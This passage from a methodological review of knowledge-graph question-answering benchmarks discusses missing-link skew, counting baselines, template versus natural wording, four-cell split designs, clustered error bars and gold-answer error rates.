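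On FB15k-237, 98.1% of two-hop query-answer pairs and 97.2% of three-hop pairs required predicting only one missing link. Of the three-hop pairs, 0.1% required predicting all three links. NELL995, a benchmark based on a different graph, had similar proportions.

Random splitting makes such a skew likely. If the builder removes each link independently with probability q, the share of k-hop paths with exactly one missing link, among those with at least one, is

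k · q · (1 − q)^(k − 1) / (1 − (1 − q)^k)

With q = 0.1, this gives 94.7% for two hops and 89.7% for three. The real shares are higher, partly because many answers can be reached by more than one path.

Since the original benchmarks had so few full-inference pairs, Gregucci and colleagues built new ones with equal numbers of pairs for each number of missing links. For three-hop queries, they sampled 10,000 pairs at each level. The table gives mean reciprocal rank in percent for four of the seven systems on FB15k-237+H, the new version of FB15k-237:

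| System | One hop, link missing | Two hops, one missing | Three hops, one missing | Two hops, both missing | Three hops, all missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNN-QE | 42.8 | 11.8 | 16.2 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| QTO | 46.7 | 14.4 | 21.4 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| ConE | 41.8 | 9.9 | 10.1 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| CLMPT | 45.3 | 6.8 | 8.3 | 5.1 | 4.5 |

When one link was missing, these four systems and one of the other three scored higher on three-hop queries than on two-hop ones. For most systems, the number of missing links affected scores far more than whether a query had two or three hops.

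Known links still add difficulty, however. QTO scored 46.7 on one-hop queries but only 21.4 on three-hop queries with one missing link, so calling the longer queries reducible to one-hop prediction understates their difficulty. One reason may be that known links can lead to many wrong bridge entities. Gregucci and colleagues found that the scores of another system, CQD, fell as the number of possible bridge entities grew.

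The overall scores exaggerate the drop between the old and new benchmarks. QTO's score on three-hop queries fell from 15.6 to 3.7, but the plain average of its scores for one, two and three missing links (21.4, 5.8 and 3.0) is 10.1. This is probably because the published score averages over queries. A query can have many answers, so equal numbers of query-answer pairs for each number of missing links don't give the three groups equal weight.

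More links can make a query easier if they add conditions on the same answer. On the original FB15k-237, QTO scored 54.6 on queries with three such conditions, compared with 46.7 on one-hop queries, because known conditions narrow the candidates. When all three links were missing, QTO scored 5.4.

A language model that answers from memory can fail on a fact it doesn't know, much as a system that searches a knowledge graph can fail on a missing link. A three-hop question that combines two famous facts with an obscure one may test little more than whether the model knows the obscure fact.

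### Counting paths instead of reasoning

*Counting Still Counts* (Brunink, Daza and colleagues, 2025) compared five of these systems with a method that needs no training. The method replaces the named entity with "anyone" and counts how many paths in the known graph lead to each possible answer. If answers tie, it keeps only the last relation and counts again, then uses each answer's total number of incoming links.

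Suppose Marie's place of birth is missing from the Curie graph and the query is for the country of her place of birth. The method counts three paths from a person through a place of birth to a country, all ending in France. It therefore answers "France", which is wrong for Marie but would be right for the other three people. The method is in effect a partial-input baseline, because it never uses the named entity.

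The table gives its mean reciprocal rank and that of the best trained system, in percent, for each path length. ICEWS18+H contains dated political events, and its missing links come from a later period than its training links.

| Benchmark | One hop, counting | One hop, best system | Two hops, counting | Two hops, best system | Three hops, counting | Three hops, best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
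| FB15k-237+H | 31.5 | 46.7 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| NELL995+H | 35.1 | 60.4 | 5.6 | 9.8 | 5.2 | 8.0 |
| ICEWS18+H | 6.1 | 16.6 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

On three-hop queries, counting nearly matched the best trained system on two of the three benchmarks. Brunink and colleagues suggest that trained systems lose their advantage because an error in one predicted link carries over to the next. They did not include CLMPT in their comparison, which scored 4.7 on the three-hop queries of FB15k-237+H in tests by Gregucci and colleagues.

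The trained systems don't simply count paths, since their top-ranked answers often differed from those of the counting method, especially on complex queries. Brunink and colleagues also took the better of the two rankings for each query, which raised QTO's three-hop score on FB15k-237+H from 3.8 to 5.6. They conclude that the methods capture complementary patterns. But picking the better ranking requires knowing the correct answer, and doing so with any two differing rankings raises the average, so some of the gain may be luck.

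### GrailQA's short paths

A benchmark can include long paths but test them only a little. In *Designing harder benchmarks for evaluating zero-shot generalizability in Question Answering*, Dutt, Khosla and colleagues examined the 3,154 zero-shot questions in GrailQA's development set, each of which contains a relation or class absent from training. Of these, 78.5% lead from one named entity to the answer in one hop, 16.6% in two hops and 0.5%, or about 17 questions, in three. Most of the rest name more than one entity.

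Dutt and colleagues then built GrailQA++, a set of 1,000 zero-shot questions divided fairly evenly among seven path shapes. Annotators wrote the questions from queries sampled from Freebase. The table gives F1 in percent for three systems from 2021 and 2022, all of which received the correct named entities:

| System | GrailQA zero-shot, all | GrailQA++, all | GrailQA++, one hop | GrailQA++, two hops | GrailQA++, three hops |
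|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNG-KBQA | 90.9 | 68.8 | 93.3 | 79.5 | 19.8 |
| ArcaneQA | 82.0 | 50.3 | 76.9 | 57.5 | 27.2 |
| BERT-Ranker | 80.7 | 56.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 | 14.5 |

RNG-KBQA scored 93.3 on one-hop questions in both benchmarks, so its overall drop comes mainly from the different mix of path shapes. ArcaneQA also did worse on GrailQA++ on questions of the same shape, which suggests the new questions are harder for it in other ways.

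The low three-hop scores don't prove that long paths are inherently hard. RNG-KBQA and BERT-Ranker choose from lists of candidate queries, and neither list includes three-hop chains. ArcaneQA can generate them, but it wrote a two-hop query for 61% of the three-hop questions. GrailQA's training set is similarly skewed towards short paths, so ArcaneQA may have learned to stop too early.

Dutt and colleagues also report that BERT-Ranker scored well on questions with two conditions without using the whole question. An example is "Which white tea grows in Fujian?", which specifies the type of tea and the region. BERT-Ranker's candidate list has no queries that combine two conditions in this way, so none of its queries for such questions matched the reference query. It still reached an F1 of 73.7, because a query with only one of the conditions can return many of the right answers.

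*PPoGA* (2026) reports 82.3% on GrailQA's zero-shot questions with GPT-3.5, higher than the 78.9% for the whole benchmark, although the zero-shot level is meant to be the hardest. The large share of one-hop questions may be one reason.

### When single errors multiply

Scores can also fall on longer paths because a model lacks some of the facts, even if it has no trouble combining the ones it knows. Suppose a model knows 90% of single facts and combines them without error. A three-hop question requires three facts. If the errors are independent, the model knows all three for 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the questions, so its score drops by 17 points.

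For links with accuracies a₁ to aₖ, the baseline is a₁ × a₂ × … × aₖ. If all links are equally easy, this gives:

| One-hop accuracy | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 86% | 81% |
| 90% | 81% | 73% | 66% |
| 80% | 64% | 51% | 41% |

A model with 90% one-hop accuracy and a three-hop score near 73% (0.9³) shows no sign of trouble combining facts. A much lower three-hop score suggests that it does have trouble, and a much higher one suggests that its errors aren't independent or that it can find answers without knowing every link.

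Errors usually aren't independent, because a model that gets one fact about a famous person right will probably get others right too. If the model is always right about the links in half the questions and right 80% of the time about the links in the other half, its one-hop accuracy is still 90%, but its three-hop baseline rises to (1 + 0.8³) / 2, or about 76%. However the errors are related, the share of questions with all three links correct must lie between 70% (no question has more than one wrong link) and 90% (the wrong links always occur together).

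These limits hold only if the 90% refers to the links in the three-hop questions. A benchmark's separate one-hop questions may use other relations or less familiar entities. Researchers can avoid this problem and the independence assumption by testing the model on every link of each path and counting the questions for which it gets every link right.

In *DTKG*, the system answered 84.2% of one-hop questions correctly. If it were equally accurate on each link of a three-hop question, it would score about 60% with independent errors and at most 84.2% with errors that always coincided. It scored 94.5%, so the three-hop questions probably had easier links or other routes to the answer. They also made up only 8.8% of the questions. Scores fell in *Improving Factuality in LLMs via Inference-Time Knowledge Graph Construction*, but that doesn't show whether the models had trouble combining facts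 unless researchers know how accurate the models were on the individual links.

The two-hop test by Yang and colleagues avoids this ambiguity by counting only queries for which the model could recall both facts, so the baseline is 100%.

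## Do scores on template questions carry over to natural questions?

Template questions contain clues that people's own questions often lack. Each has a word or phrase for every relation on the path, in path order or exact reverse order, and uses the head entity's name as it appears in the graph. Someone who has never seen the graph doesn't know the names of its relations or how many links separate the entity from the answer.

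Here are three ways to ask about the path from Irène Joliot-Curie to Poland:

| Wording | Question | Relations that the question expresses |
|---|---|---|
| Template | What is the country of the place of birth of the mother of Irène Joliot-Curie? | All three, in reverse path order |
| Light rewording | In which country was Irène Joliot-Curie's mother born? | All three, with "born" for "place of birth" |
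| As a person might ask | Which country outside France did Irène Curie have roots in? | Only "country" |

To answer the last question, a system has to recognise "Irène Curie" and work out that "roots" refers to where her parents came from. But the question is also vaguer, since "roots" could include grandparents, and a system that follows a different path through the graph may still have interpreted it correctly. A lower score on natural questions can therefore come from the system's difficulty with the wording or from vagueness in the questions, and few experiments separate the two causes.

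Much of the wording in template questions is unnecessary. *ChronoQG* (2026), a benchmark about facts tied to dates, used a language model to rewrite template questions so they sounded natural. The rewritten questions were 57% shorter on average and shared few word sequences with the originals, but kept about 95% of the entities.

### From SimpleQuestions to search queries

SimpleQuestions annotators wrote their own questions, but they did so while looking at a triple and often reused the relation's name. For the relation between a musician and a genre, they tended to write "What type of music…?" WebQSP, whose questions come from Google's search suggestions, has "What music did Beethoven compose?" for the same relation.

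Han, Topić and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical analysis of existing systems and datasets*, tested whether success on SimpleQuestions, which Petrochuk and Zettlemoyer had called "nearly solved", carried over to other questions about Freebase. They took four question sets, kept only questions that a single triple can answer, and tested four systems. The table gives accuracy in percent for two of the sets:

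| System | Trained and tested on SimpleQuestions | Trained on SimpleQuestions, tested on WebQSP | Trained and tested on WebQSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BuboQA | 74.8 | 41.8 | 61.2 |
| HR-BiLSTM | 72.3 | 35.3 | 49.9 |
| KBQA-Adapter | 72.0 | 36.3 | 49.4 |
| KEQA | 75.4 | 40.4 | 65.2 |

SimpleQuestions has nearly 60 times as many training questions as the filtered WebQSP, but every system scored 13 to 25 points higher on WebQSP when trained on WebQSP than when trained on SimpleQuestions. WebQSP is also harder, even with training sets of equal size. When Han and colleagues cut the SimpleQuestions training set to the size of WebQSP's, the two systems they tried still scored about ten points or more higher on SimpleQuestions than on WebQSP.

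Most of the loss from switching training sets came from errors in choosing the relation. When trained on SimpleQuestions instead of WebQSP, BuboQA had the right entity among its 50 candidates for 76% of WebQSP questions, down from 78%. It had the right relation among its top five for 78%, down from 91%. People ask about a relation in many different ways, while they write an entity's name in much the same way.

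The scoring exaggerates the drop, because a system gets credit only if it chooses the same relation as the benchmark. For "Who is Aidan Davis?", the benchmark's relation is his profession, and a system that chose "notable types" got no credit, although that relation led to the same answer. Han and colleagues examined 309 cases in which a system was marked correct after training on WebQSP but not after training on SimpleQuestions. In 98 of them, the system had chosen a different relation that still led to the right answer.

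These systems were built before large language models became the standard approach to the task. Newer systems that don't train on the benchmark may still depend on the relation being named in the question.

### One path in three wordings

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ADAPATH*, varied the wording while keeping the path and the answer the same. Their benchmark, BIOSTRAT-QA, has 4,568 records from PrimeKG, a graph of drugs, genes, diseases and related entities. Each record contains a path of one to three hops and three questions about it, all written by the language model GPT-5.4. Applied to the Curie graph, the three levels would look like this:

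| Level | What the question reveals | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Every relation and bridge entity by name | In which country is Warsaw, the place of birth of Irène Joliot-Curie's mother, Marie Curie? |
| Implicit | A description of the path without those names | Which country did the woman who gave birth to Irène Joliot-Curie originally come from? |
| Bare | Only the head entity and the type of answer | Which country is linked to Irène Joliot-Curie? |

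The explicit level gives even more help than a normal template, which leaves out the bridge entities.

The table gives exact-match scores (%) on the 1,179 test records, with Llama 3.1 70B as the language model. ToG and PoG search the graph one hop at a time. AdaPath, which Kim and colleagues propose, first looks for similar training questions, then uses their path patterns to guide its search of the graph.

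| System | Explicit | Implicit | Bare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without the graph | 39.2 | 39.5 | 36.7 |
| ToG | 43.2 | 42.3 | 34.5 |
| PoG | 44.7 | 43.1 | 31.8 |
| AdaPath | 71.3 | 68.5 | 56.5 |

Replacing the names with a description lowered these systems' scores by less than three points. Removing the description as well lowered the three graph systems' scores by another 8 to 12 points. Their scores depended mostly on whether the question described the path at all, rather than on whether it used the graph's own terms.

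Some of the loss on bare questions is probably unavoidable. In the Curie example, "France" is as good an answer as "Poland". The scoring accepts equivalent answers, but a question about which disease is "linked to" a drug can have true answers that lie on quite different paths. Kim and colleagues let GPT-5.4 add a description of the answer to the question at every level, which may be why the model without the graph did almost equally well on all three levels.

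Kim and colleagues attribute older systems' failures on multi-hop questions to missing clues and to the density of the graph, in which an entity has 125 links on average. Density looks like the bigger problem for PoG on three-hop questions. PoG scored 15.7% on explicit questions, 17.1% on implicit ones and 16.1% on bare ones, so spelling out the whole path in the question didn't help. The model without the graph scored about 34% on the same questions.

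AdaPath's better results depend partly on familiar path patterns, because the training and test sets share them. The right pattern was among its top five for 83% of explicit, 71% of implicit and 66% of bare questions. AdaPath can evidently recognise a known pattern from looser wording, but the benchmark doesn't test it on new patterns.

Kim and colleagues also used STaRK-Prime, an older benchmark on the same graph with 2,801 machine-written questions and 98 written by people. AdaPath scored 46.9% on the machine-written questions and 43.9% on the human ones, and PoG scored 41.4% and 40.8%. ToG fell further, from 32.1% to 22.4%. Each score on the human questions has a margin of error of roughly eight to ten points, and the two sets cover different facts. The results show no sign of a large drop across all three systems on human wording, but there are too few human questions to rule out a moderate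 one.

### Questions that hide their path

*HiddenPathQA* (Jo and Choi, 2026) presents a benchmark of questions that name none of their relations. Its main example is "Which condition could Andrew have due to family history?" The words "family history" stand for nearly all of the path, which goes from Andrew to his father, to his father's father, to that man's medical condition, and then to the class of hereditary disorders.

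They argue that each of the three main ways of using a language model with a graph goes wrong here:

- A system that searches hop by hop may choose "father" first. Nothing in the question then suggests choosing "father" again, so the system jumps to "medical condition" or "cause of death" too early.
- A system that plans the path before looking at the graph treats "family history" as a medical term and plans a path that starts with a relation like "cause of death".
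- A system that retrieves the triples most similar to the question finds "family name" and "family", because these contain the same word.

Logs of individual questions support the last two explanations. One question asks which inherited disorder Luise von der Pfalz might be at risk of. The answer is gout, which her great-grandfather James VI and I had. KAPING, a similarity-based system, retrieved only the first two of the links it needed, along with facts about the name "Luise", such as that it is written in the Latin script. For another question, the planning system KARPA had the right first relation in its list but left it out of its plan. The log for ToG, a hop-by-hop system, doesn't record which relations it chose at the second hop, so it can't confirm the first explanation.

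To make the benchmark, Jo and Choi collected 85,320 paths of two to six hops from Wikidata. GPT-5-mini selected paths that it could express briefly without naming the relations, and drafted 7,615 questions. Jo and Choi checked these by hand and kept 1,055. Each question has five answer options, including "None".

They tested every system twice, once with the real names and once with meaningless codes such as "E_0321" in their place, so that the model couldn't rely on remembered facts. These are percentages correct with GPT-5-mini as the language model:

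| System | How it uses the graph | Real names | Codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | Not at all | 69.1 | 23.1 |
| ToG | Hop by hop | 55.1 | 32.4 |
| R2-KG | Hop by hop | 66.6 | 40.9 |
| KARPA | Plans first | 44.3 | 36.0 |
| KAPING | Retrieves similar triples | 70.1 | 41.7 |
| TieredHolistic | Compares whole relation paths with the question | 82.5 | 59.6 |
| Model given the gold path | – | 97.9 | 90.1 |

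Always choosing option "b" would score 26%. With real names, KAPING was the only older system to beat the model without the graph, and only by one point. TieredHolistic, one of two methods that Jo and Choi propose, gives the model all the available relation paths of a given length together, so the model doesn't have to choose a relation at each hop.

The low scores can't be attributed to wording alone, since these questions also have longer paths than most benchmarks. A smaller experiment is more informative. Jo and Choi took 100 questions each from MetaQA and ComplexWebQuestions and reworded them to hide the relations, keeping the paths and answers. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro:

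| System | MetaQA, original | MetaQA, reworded | ComplexWebQuestions, original | ComplexWebQuestions, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model without the graph | 75.0 | 70.0 | 78.7 | 75.3 |
| KARPA | 73.0 | 54.3 | 76.3 | 70.3 |
| PoG | 81.3 | 65.7 | 84.0 | 73.7 |
| TieredHolistic | 96.3 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 91.7 |

On both benchmarks, PoG did better than the model without the graph when the questions had their original wording, but worse when they had the new wording. A developer who relied on the original scores would have concluded that adding PoG's graph search helps.

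The rewording also made some questions less exact. One MetaQA question was originally about which actors appear in films by the director of *A Bridge Too Far*. In the new version, the answer is "a leading face in another film by the same creative mind". The "creative mind" could be the director, Richard Attenborough, or the screenwriter, William Goldman, and they worked on different films. TieredHolistic's small losses suggest that most of the questions remained answerable, so vagueness probably doesn't account for all of the other systems' losses.

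HiddenPathQA itself has a related weakness. One of its questions is for which condition the drug irbesartan has "established clinical benefit". The gold path leads from the drug to a protein, to the gene that encodes it, and to high blood pressure, which is associated with that gene. The answer is right, but such a path doesn't establish that a drug works. Someone asking this question would mean the relation "medical condition treated". Jo and Choi discard questions whose answer is one link away, so the relation that best fits the question is missing by design. A system that doesn't follow the gold path here may have understood the question better than the path reflects.

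### How wording affects recall from memory

A language model without a graph doesn't have to find a relation path, but it can still give different answers to different wordings. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced ParaRel to measure this. ParaRel has several templates for each relation, such as "[X] premiered on [Y]" and "[X] originally aired on [Y]", and the model fills in the tail entity. *UniArk* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2024) introduced ParaTrex, a larger collection that includes some very short and some very long templates.

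| Collection | Relations | Templates | Templates per relation | Who wrote the templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 38 | 328 | 2 to 20, average 8.6 | People, using earlier collections and Wikipedia sentences |
| ParaTrex | 40 | 1,526 | 26 to 47, average 38.2 | GPT-3.5, with people removing poor ones |

Consistency is the share of template pairs for which the model gives the same answer about the same head entity. A relation with n templates has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If the model answers "Warsaw" for eight of nine templates and "Paris" for the other, 28 of the 36 pairs agree, so consistency is 78%.

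BERT-large, the most consistent model that Elazar and colleagues tested, was 61.1% consistent, even though it only had to choose from a list of possible tails. It answered 48.1% of questions correctly in the standard wording, but only 29.5% correctly in every wording. High consistency doesn't prove knowledge, since a program that always gives the relation's most common answer is 100% consistent but 23.1% accurate.

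Training on one template can widen the gap between wordings. Yang, He and colleagues trained a small add-on for BERT-large on a single template per relation. Its F1 was 32.1 on those templates, 27.3 on ParaRel's and 24.7 on ParaTrex's. The researchers acknowledge that some templates are unidiomatic, such as "[X] works as [Y]" without "a" or "an", so the model may sometimes have failed because of bad grammar rather than unfamiliar wording.

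BERT dates from 2018, and newer models are less sensitive to wording on average. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on carefully checked paraphrases. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions unrelated to SimpleQuestions, GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% correctly in the original wording and 37.4% on average across all wordings. But gains on some questions offset losses on others, and for 29.7% of the questions, its replies fell into more than one of three categories (correct, wrong and declined to answer). That figure overstates how often the model's correctness depended on wording, because some replies changed only between a wrong answer and no answer.

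*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) reports that accuracy varied little across five templates, with a standard deviation of at most 5.2 points, but that two models swapped ranks when the templates changed from statements to questions. A single template may be enough for a rough overall score, but its results are weak evidence that one model knows slightly more than another, or that a model doesn't know a particular fact.

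### What templates do better

Template questions are more likely than paraphrased ones to match their gold answers. Egami and colleagues checked 100 of their household questions by hand and found that 99 were accurate in template form. Paraphrasing preserved the meaning of 94 and changed the meaning of the other six. If such errors are equally common in the whole benchmark, even a perfect system could lose about six points on the paraphrased version.

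Templates also let a researcher change one thing at a time. Adding "the country of" to a question about someone's place of birth adds one hop and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. If people wrote both questions, the wording would change too, and any difference in scores would be harder to interpret.

Questions written by a language model may also have that model's style, which could make them easier for that model or related ones. GPT-5-mini drafted the questions for HiddenPathQA and was one of the two models tested on the full benchmark. Handwritten templates avoid this problem. Neither HiddenPathQA nor BIOSTRAT-QA uses questions from real users, so their results show how models perform when a question omits its path, but not how often people ask such questions.

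### Which uses need natural wording

Natural wording matters most when a score is meant to predict how well a system will serve its users. In *FRASE*, scores fell even when people only reworded familiar templates. *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026) compared nine carefully designed questions about one graph with five questions that domain experts asked about another, on the hyenas of Ngorongoro. GPT-5.2 and o3-mini both wrote correct queries for all nine designed questions, so those results gave no reason to prefer either model. On the experts' questions, GPT-5.2 got four right and o3-mini three. This comparison can't isolate the effect of wording, because it has only five expert questions and they are about a different graph.

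| Purpose of the score | Suitable wording |
|---|---|
| Choosing a system to answer people's questions | Questions from its intended users |
| Showing that a system can find a path that the question doesn't spell out | Natural questions that don't name the relations, with a check for other valid answers |
| Estimating which facts a language model knows | Several templates per relation |
| Testing whether a model absorbed new facts | Templates, plus a reworded set like MegaWikiQA's |
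| Comparing different path lengths over the same facts | Templates |
| Checking whether a program can follow a given path through the graph | Templates, or formal queries with no English at all |

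## How should such a benchmark be built and its scores reported?

A head-entity split tests new entities with familiar wording, and an unseen-template split tests new wording, usually with familiar entities. If a builder applies both and reports one score, a drop could come from either change. Crossing the two splits gives four test cells, which show how much each change lowers the score.

### The four-cell design

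The builder needs at least two templates per relation and proceeds as follows:

1. Divide the head entities at random into a seen group and an unseen group.
2. Reserve one template per relation for testing.
3. Set aside some triples about the seen entities for testing. Turn their other triples into training questions, using only the training templates.
4. Ask about every test triple twice, once with a training template and once with the reserved one.

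Without the third step, the questions about seen entities would only repeat facts from training.

The table gives invented scores for a language model that trains on such a benchmark and then answers from memory. One training question asks for Pierre Curie's spouse, and none names Marie Curie.

| Head entity | Template | Example | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | Seen | What is the place of birth of Pierre Curie? | 84% |
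| Seen | Unseen | Where was Pierre Curie born? | 70% |
| Unseen | Seen | What is the place of birth of Marie Curie? | 72% |
| Unseen | Unseen | Where was Marie Curie born? | 50% |

**New wording** lowers the model's score on seen entities by 14 points. Both wordings are used for the same triples, so harder facts can't explain the loss, but an ambiguous or clumsy reserved template could. Reserving a different template in each of several runs makes the result depend less on any one template. *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (2017) describes ten such runs. The researchers replaced each unseen template, such as "What did x do for a living?", with a familiar one, such as "What is x's job?", and kept the rest of the test set. Their system's F1 was only about 3.5 points lower on the unseen wording.

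The model scores 12 points lower on new entities when the templates are familiar. Part of this gap may be chance, because the two cells contain different people. The builder can reduce this problem by swapping the two groups, training again and averaging the results. The gap measures how much the model gains from other training questions about an entity, but not whether it learned answers or only hints from them. Even a gap of zero wouldn't rule out leakage, because common answers and pretraining text can raise all four scores.

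Making both changes together lowers the score by 34 points, more than the sum of the separate losses, 14 and 12. If the losses added up, the last cell would be 58%, and if each change removed a fixed proportion of the correct answers, it would be 60%. One possible reason is that the model can guess from either a familiar name or familiar wording, and loses both when the two changes are combined. The four scores aren't enough to confirm this.

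Existing benchmarks cover parts of this design. *FHIRPath-QA* (2026), about the health records of 100 patients, has separate tests for new paraphrases, new templates and new types of record, but none for new patients. *Can Pre-trained Vision and Language Models Answer Visual Information-Seeking Questions?* (2023) scores new entities separately from new questions about seen entities, then combines the two into a harmonic mean. A model with scores of 80% and 60% gets almost the same mean as one with 69% and 68%, so the separate scores are more useful.

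The choice of cell can also change which system scores higher. On the family questions of Hernandez and colleagues, EmbedKGQA scored 94.7% and TransferNet 89.4% with the original wording. When the questions were reworded, EmbedKGQA fell to 17.4% and TransferNet to 42.8%.

### Baselines and breakdowns

Each cell also needs scores for programs that lack part of the question. Suppose that these programs get the following results in the hardest cell:

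| Input | Correct |
|---|---|
| Full question | 50% |
| The relation, answered with its most common training answer | 22% |
| The template without the entity | 18% |
| The entity without the template | 11% |

The template-only model does worse than the majority-answer program because it must work out the relation from unfamiliar wording. Subtracting the program's 22 from the tested model's 50 doesn't give the share of facts the tested model knows, because it may also know some of the answers the program guesses correctly. It is better to also report the tested model's score on questions that all three baselines get wrong, although these may have more obscure answers.

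An overall score also depends on how many questions each relation has. Suppose 700 of 1,000 questions ask for citizenship and the model gets 60% of them right, while the other 300 cover ten relations and the model gets 20% right on each. The average over questions is 48%, but the average over relations is 24%. Reporting the score for every relation lets readers see both.

Scores should also be reported separately for each path length. In the single-answer Wikidata benchmark of Hernandez and colleagues, 61% of the multi-hop questions have two hops, 27% have three and 11% have four, so an overall score mostly reflects two-hop questions. All of the benchmark's one-hop questions are in the training set, so there are no unseen one-hop questions for comparison.

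Builders should report multi-hop scores beside one-hop scores for the same facts. *Triggering Multi-Hop Reasoning for Question Answering in Language Models* (2023) creates the one-hop questions by applying handwritten templates to the triples behind each two-hop question.

### Questions about one entity are not independent

A model that knows Marie Curie's birthplace probably also knows her spouse. Five questions about her therefore provide less information about the model than five questions about different people. Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a paper on cultural values in language models, credits to Kish. If every entity has m questions,

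design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

where r is the correlation between scores on two questions about the same entity. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the number of independent questions that would measure the score equally well.

Gottesman and Geva's test set has 3,821 questions about 694 entities, or 5.5 per entity. If the correlation r between answers about the same entity is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4.5 × 0.3 = 2.35, so the 3,821 questions give about as much information as 1,600 independent questions. For a model that is right 60% of the time, this correlation means that its chance of answering a question correctly is 72% if it got another question about the same entity right, and 42% if it got that question wrong.

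| Correlation r | Design effect | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3,821 |
| 0.1 | 1.45 | 2,635 |
| 0.3 | 2.35 | 1,626 |
| 0.5 | 3.25 | 1,176 |
| 1 | 5.50 | 695 |

When r = 1, the result is the number of entities, apart from rounding. Gottesman and Geva's own correlations don't have this problem because their probe makes one prediction per entity.

Uneven groups make the loss larger. If half the entities had one question and half had ten, the average would still be 5.5, but most questions would belong to large groups. The design effect would rise to about 3.5, leaving the equivalent of 1,100 questions.

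The value of 0.3 is an assumption, but real tests have similar correlations. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared standard errors, which measure the typical chance error in a score, with and without a correction for grouped questions. The correction multiplied them by 1.10 on RACE-H and 3.05 on DROP, which both have several questions per text, and by 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions in ten languages. By the formula above, these factors imply correlations of roughly 0.1 for RACE-H, 0.5 for DROP and 0.3 for MGSM.

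A researcher can calculate the corrected standard error without estimating r:

SE = (1/n) · √( Σₑ ( Σᵢ (sₑᵢ − s̄) )² )

Here n is the number of questions, sₑᵢ is the score on question i about entity e, and s̄ is the overall score. The inner sum adds up how far the scores on one entity's questions deviate from s̄. If a model gets all of one entity's questions right and all of another's wrong, these sums are large, and so is the standard error.

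Resampling by entity gives a similar result and also works for more complicated measures:

1. Draw 694 entities at random from the 694 in the test set, allowing repeats, and take all the questions of each.
2. Calculate the score on this sample.
3. Repeat several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

The software library *evalci* (2026) resamples whole groups in this way. Resampling individual questions would treat them as independent and make the range too narrow. If each of the four cells had 1,000 questions, with 5.5 per entity and r = 0.3, the 12-point entity gap would have a margin of error of 5.5 points instead of 3.6.

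To compare two models, a researcher should use the same resampled entities for both and record the difference in their scores on each resample, which removes much of the chance variation in difficulty. Comparing six models with one another involves fifteen pairs, so at least one difference can easily look significant by chance. *evalci* adjusts for the number of comparisons, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's methods to any number of models.

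These methods usually need at least about 50 groups, according to *GYROval*. It warns that with 11 to 20 groups, tests meant to have a 5% false-positive rate have a rate of 8% to 12%. For small grouped test sets, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a Bayesian method that models the groups directly.

Resampling by entity also doesn't show how much a score depends on the choice of templates. *FHIRPath-QA* tests performance on new templates with only four held-out templates, so the result may depend heavily on those four, however many patients the questions cover. Reporting a separate score for each template would show whether it does.

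### How many gold answers are correct?

Splits and error bars can't compensate for wrong gold answers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues checked more than 1,000 questions from 16 benchmarks for *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* (2025), a paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Two annotators reviewed each question and settled disagreements by discussion. On average, they judged 57% correct.

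| Benchmark | Questions checked | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| FreebaseQA | 60 | 98.7% |
| WebQSP | 100 | 52.0% |
| ComplexWebQuestions | 300 | 49.3% |
| LC-QuAD, both versions | 60 | 38.3% |
| GrailQA | 60 | 30.0% |
| MetaQA | 60 | 20.0% |

The figures are rough. A sample of 60 has a margin of error of up to 13 points. The benchmark scores in the paper's table average 56% rather than 57%, and its text gives 25% for MetaQA.

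Some answers are plainly wrong. WebQSP's answer to where Andy Murray started playing tennis is "2005", and QALD-9-Plus names Chelsea Clinton as the person married to Bill Clinton's daughter. Other answers are outdated or incomplete. The annotators rejected a MetaQA answer listing the release years of Roman Polanski's films partly because it lacked a film from 2023. MetaQA comes with its own fixed film graph, so a system that searches this graph can't be expected to find that film. For such a system, the 20% figure probably exaggerates the problem.

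Scores on these benchmarks can be much higher than the share of gold answers that are correct. Sun and colleagues' search model scored 91.7% on WebQSP, so it must have matched many gold answers that the annotators would reject. Some of those matches may still be true, since a system can name one correct answer from an incomplete list. Others may reflect similar errors that the model learned from the training set.

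Correct answers alone don't make a useful benchmark either. GPT-4o answered 90.4% of FreebaseQA's questions without a graph.

### KGQAGen

Zhang and colleagues propose KGQAGen, a program in which a language model writes the questions and a database query checks the answers. It works in four steps:

1. Start with an entity from Wikipedia's list of vital articles and take about 15 of its neighbours in Wikidata.
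2. Ask GPT-4.1 whether these triples support a clear question with at least two hops. If not, GPT-4.1 chooses entities to explore, and the program adds some of their neighbours and asks again.
3. Have GPT-4.1 write the question, the answers, a database query and a list of the triples that support the answer.
4. Run the query on Wikidata and keep the question if the results match the answers. Otherwise, a smaller model revises the query up to three times before the program discards the question.

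The program produced 15,451 questions from 16,000 starting entities, and 10,787 of them passed the check. Zhang and colleagues inspected 300 questions and found 289 (96.3%) correct.

They then tested models from 2023 to 2025. The table gives accuracy in percent, with GPT-4o-mini judging answers that failed exact match:

| Language model | Alone | With graph search | With the supporting triples |
|---|---|---|---|
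| LLaMA2-7B | 12.3 | 27.3 (RoG) | 73.8 |
| GPT-4o | 54.2 | 60.2 (PoG) | 84.9 |
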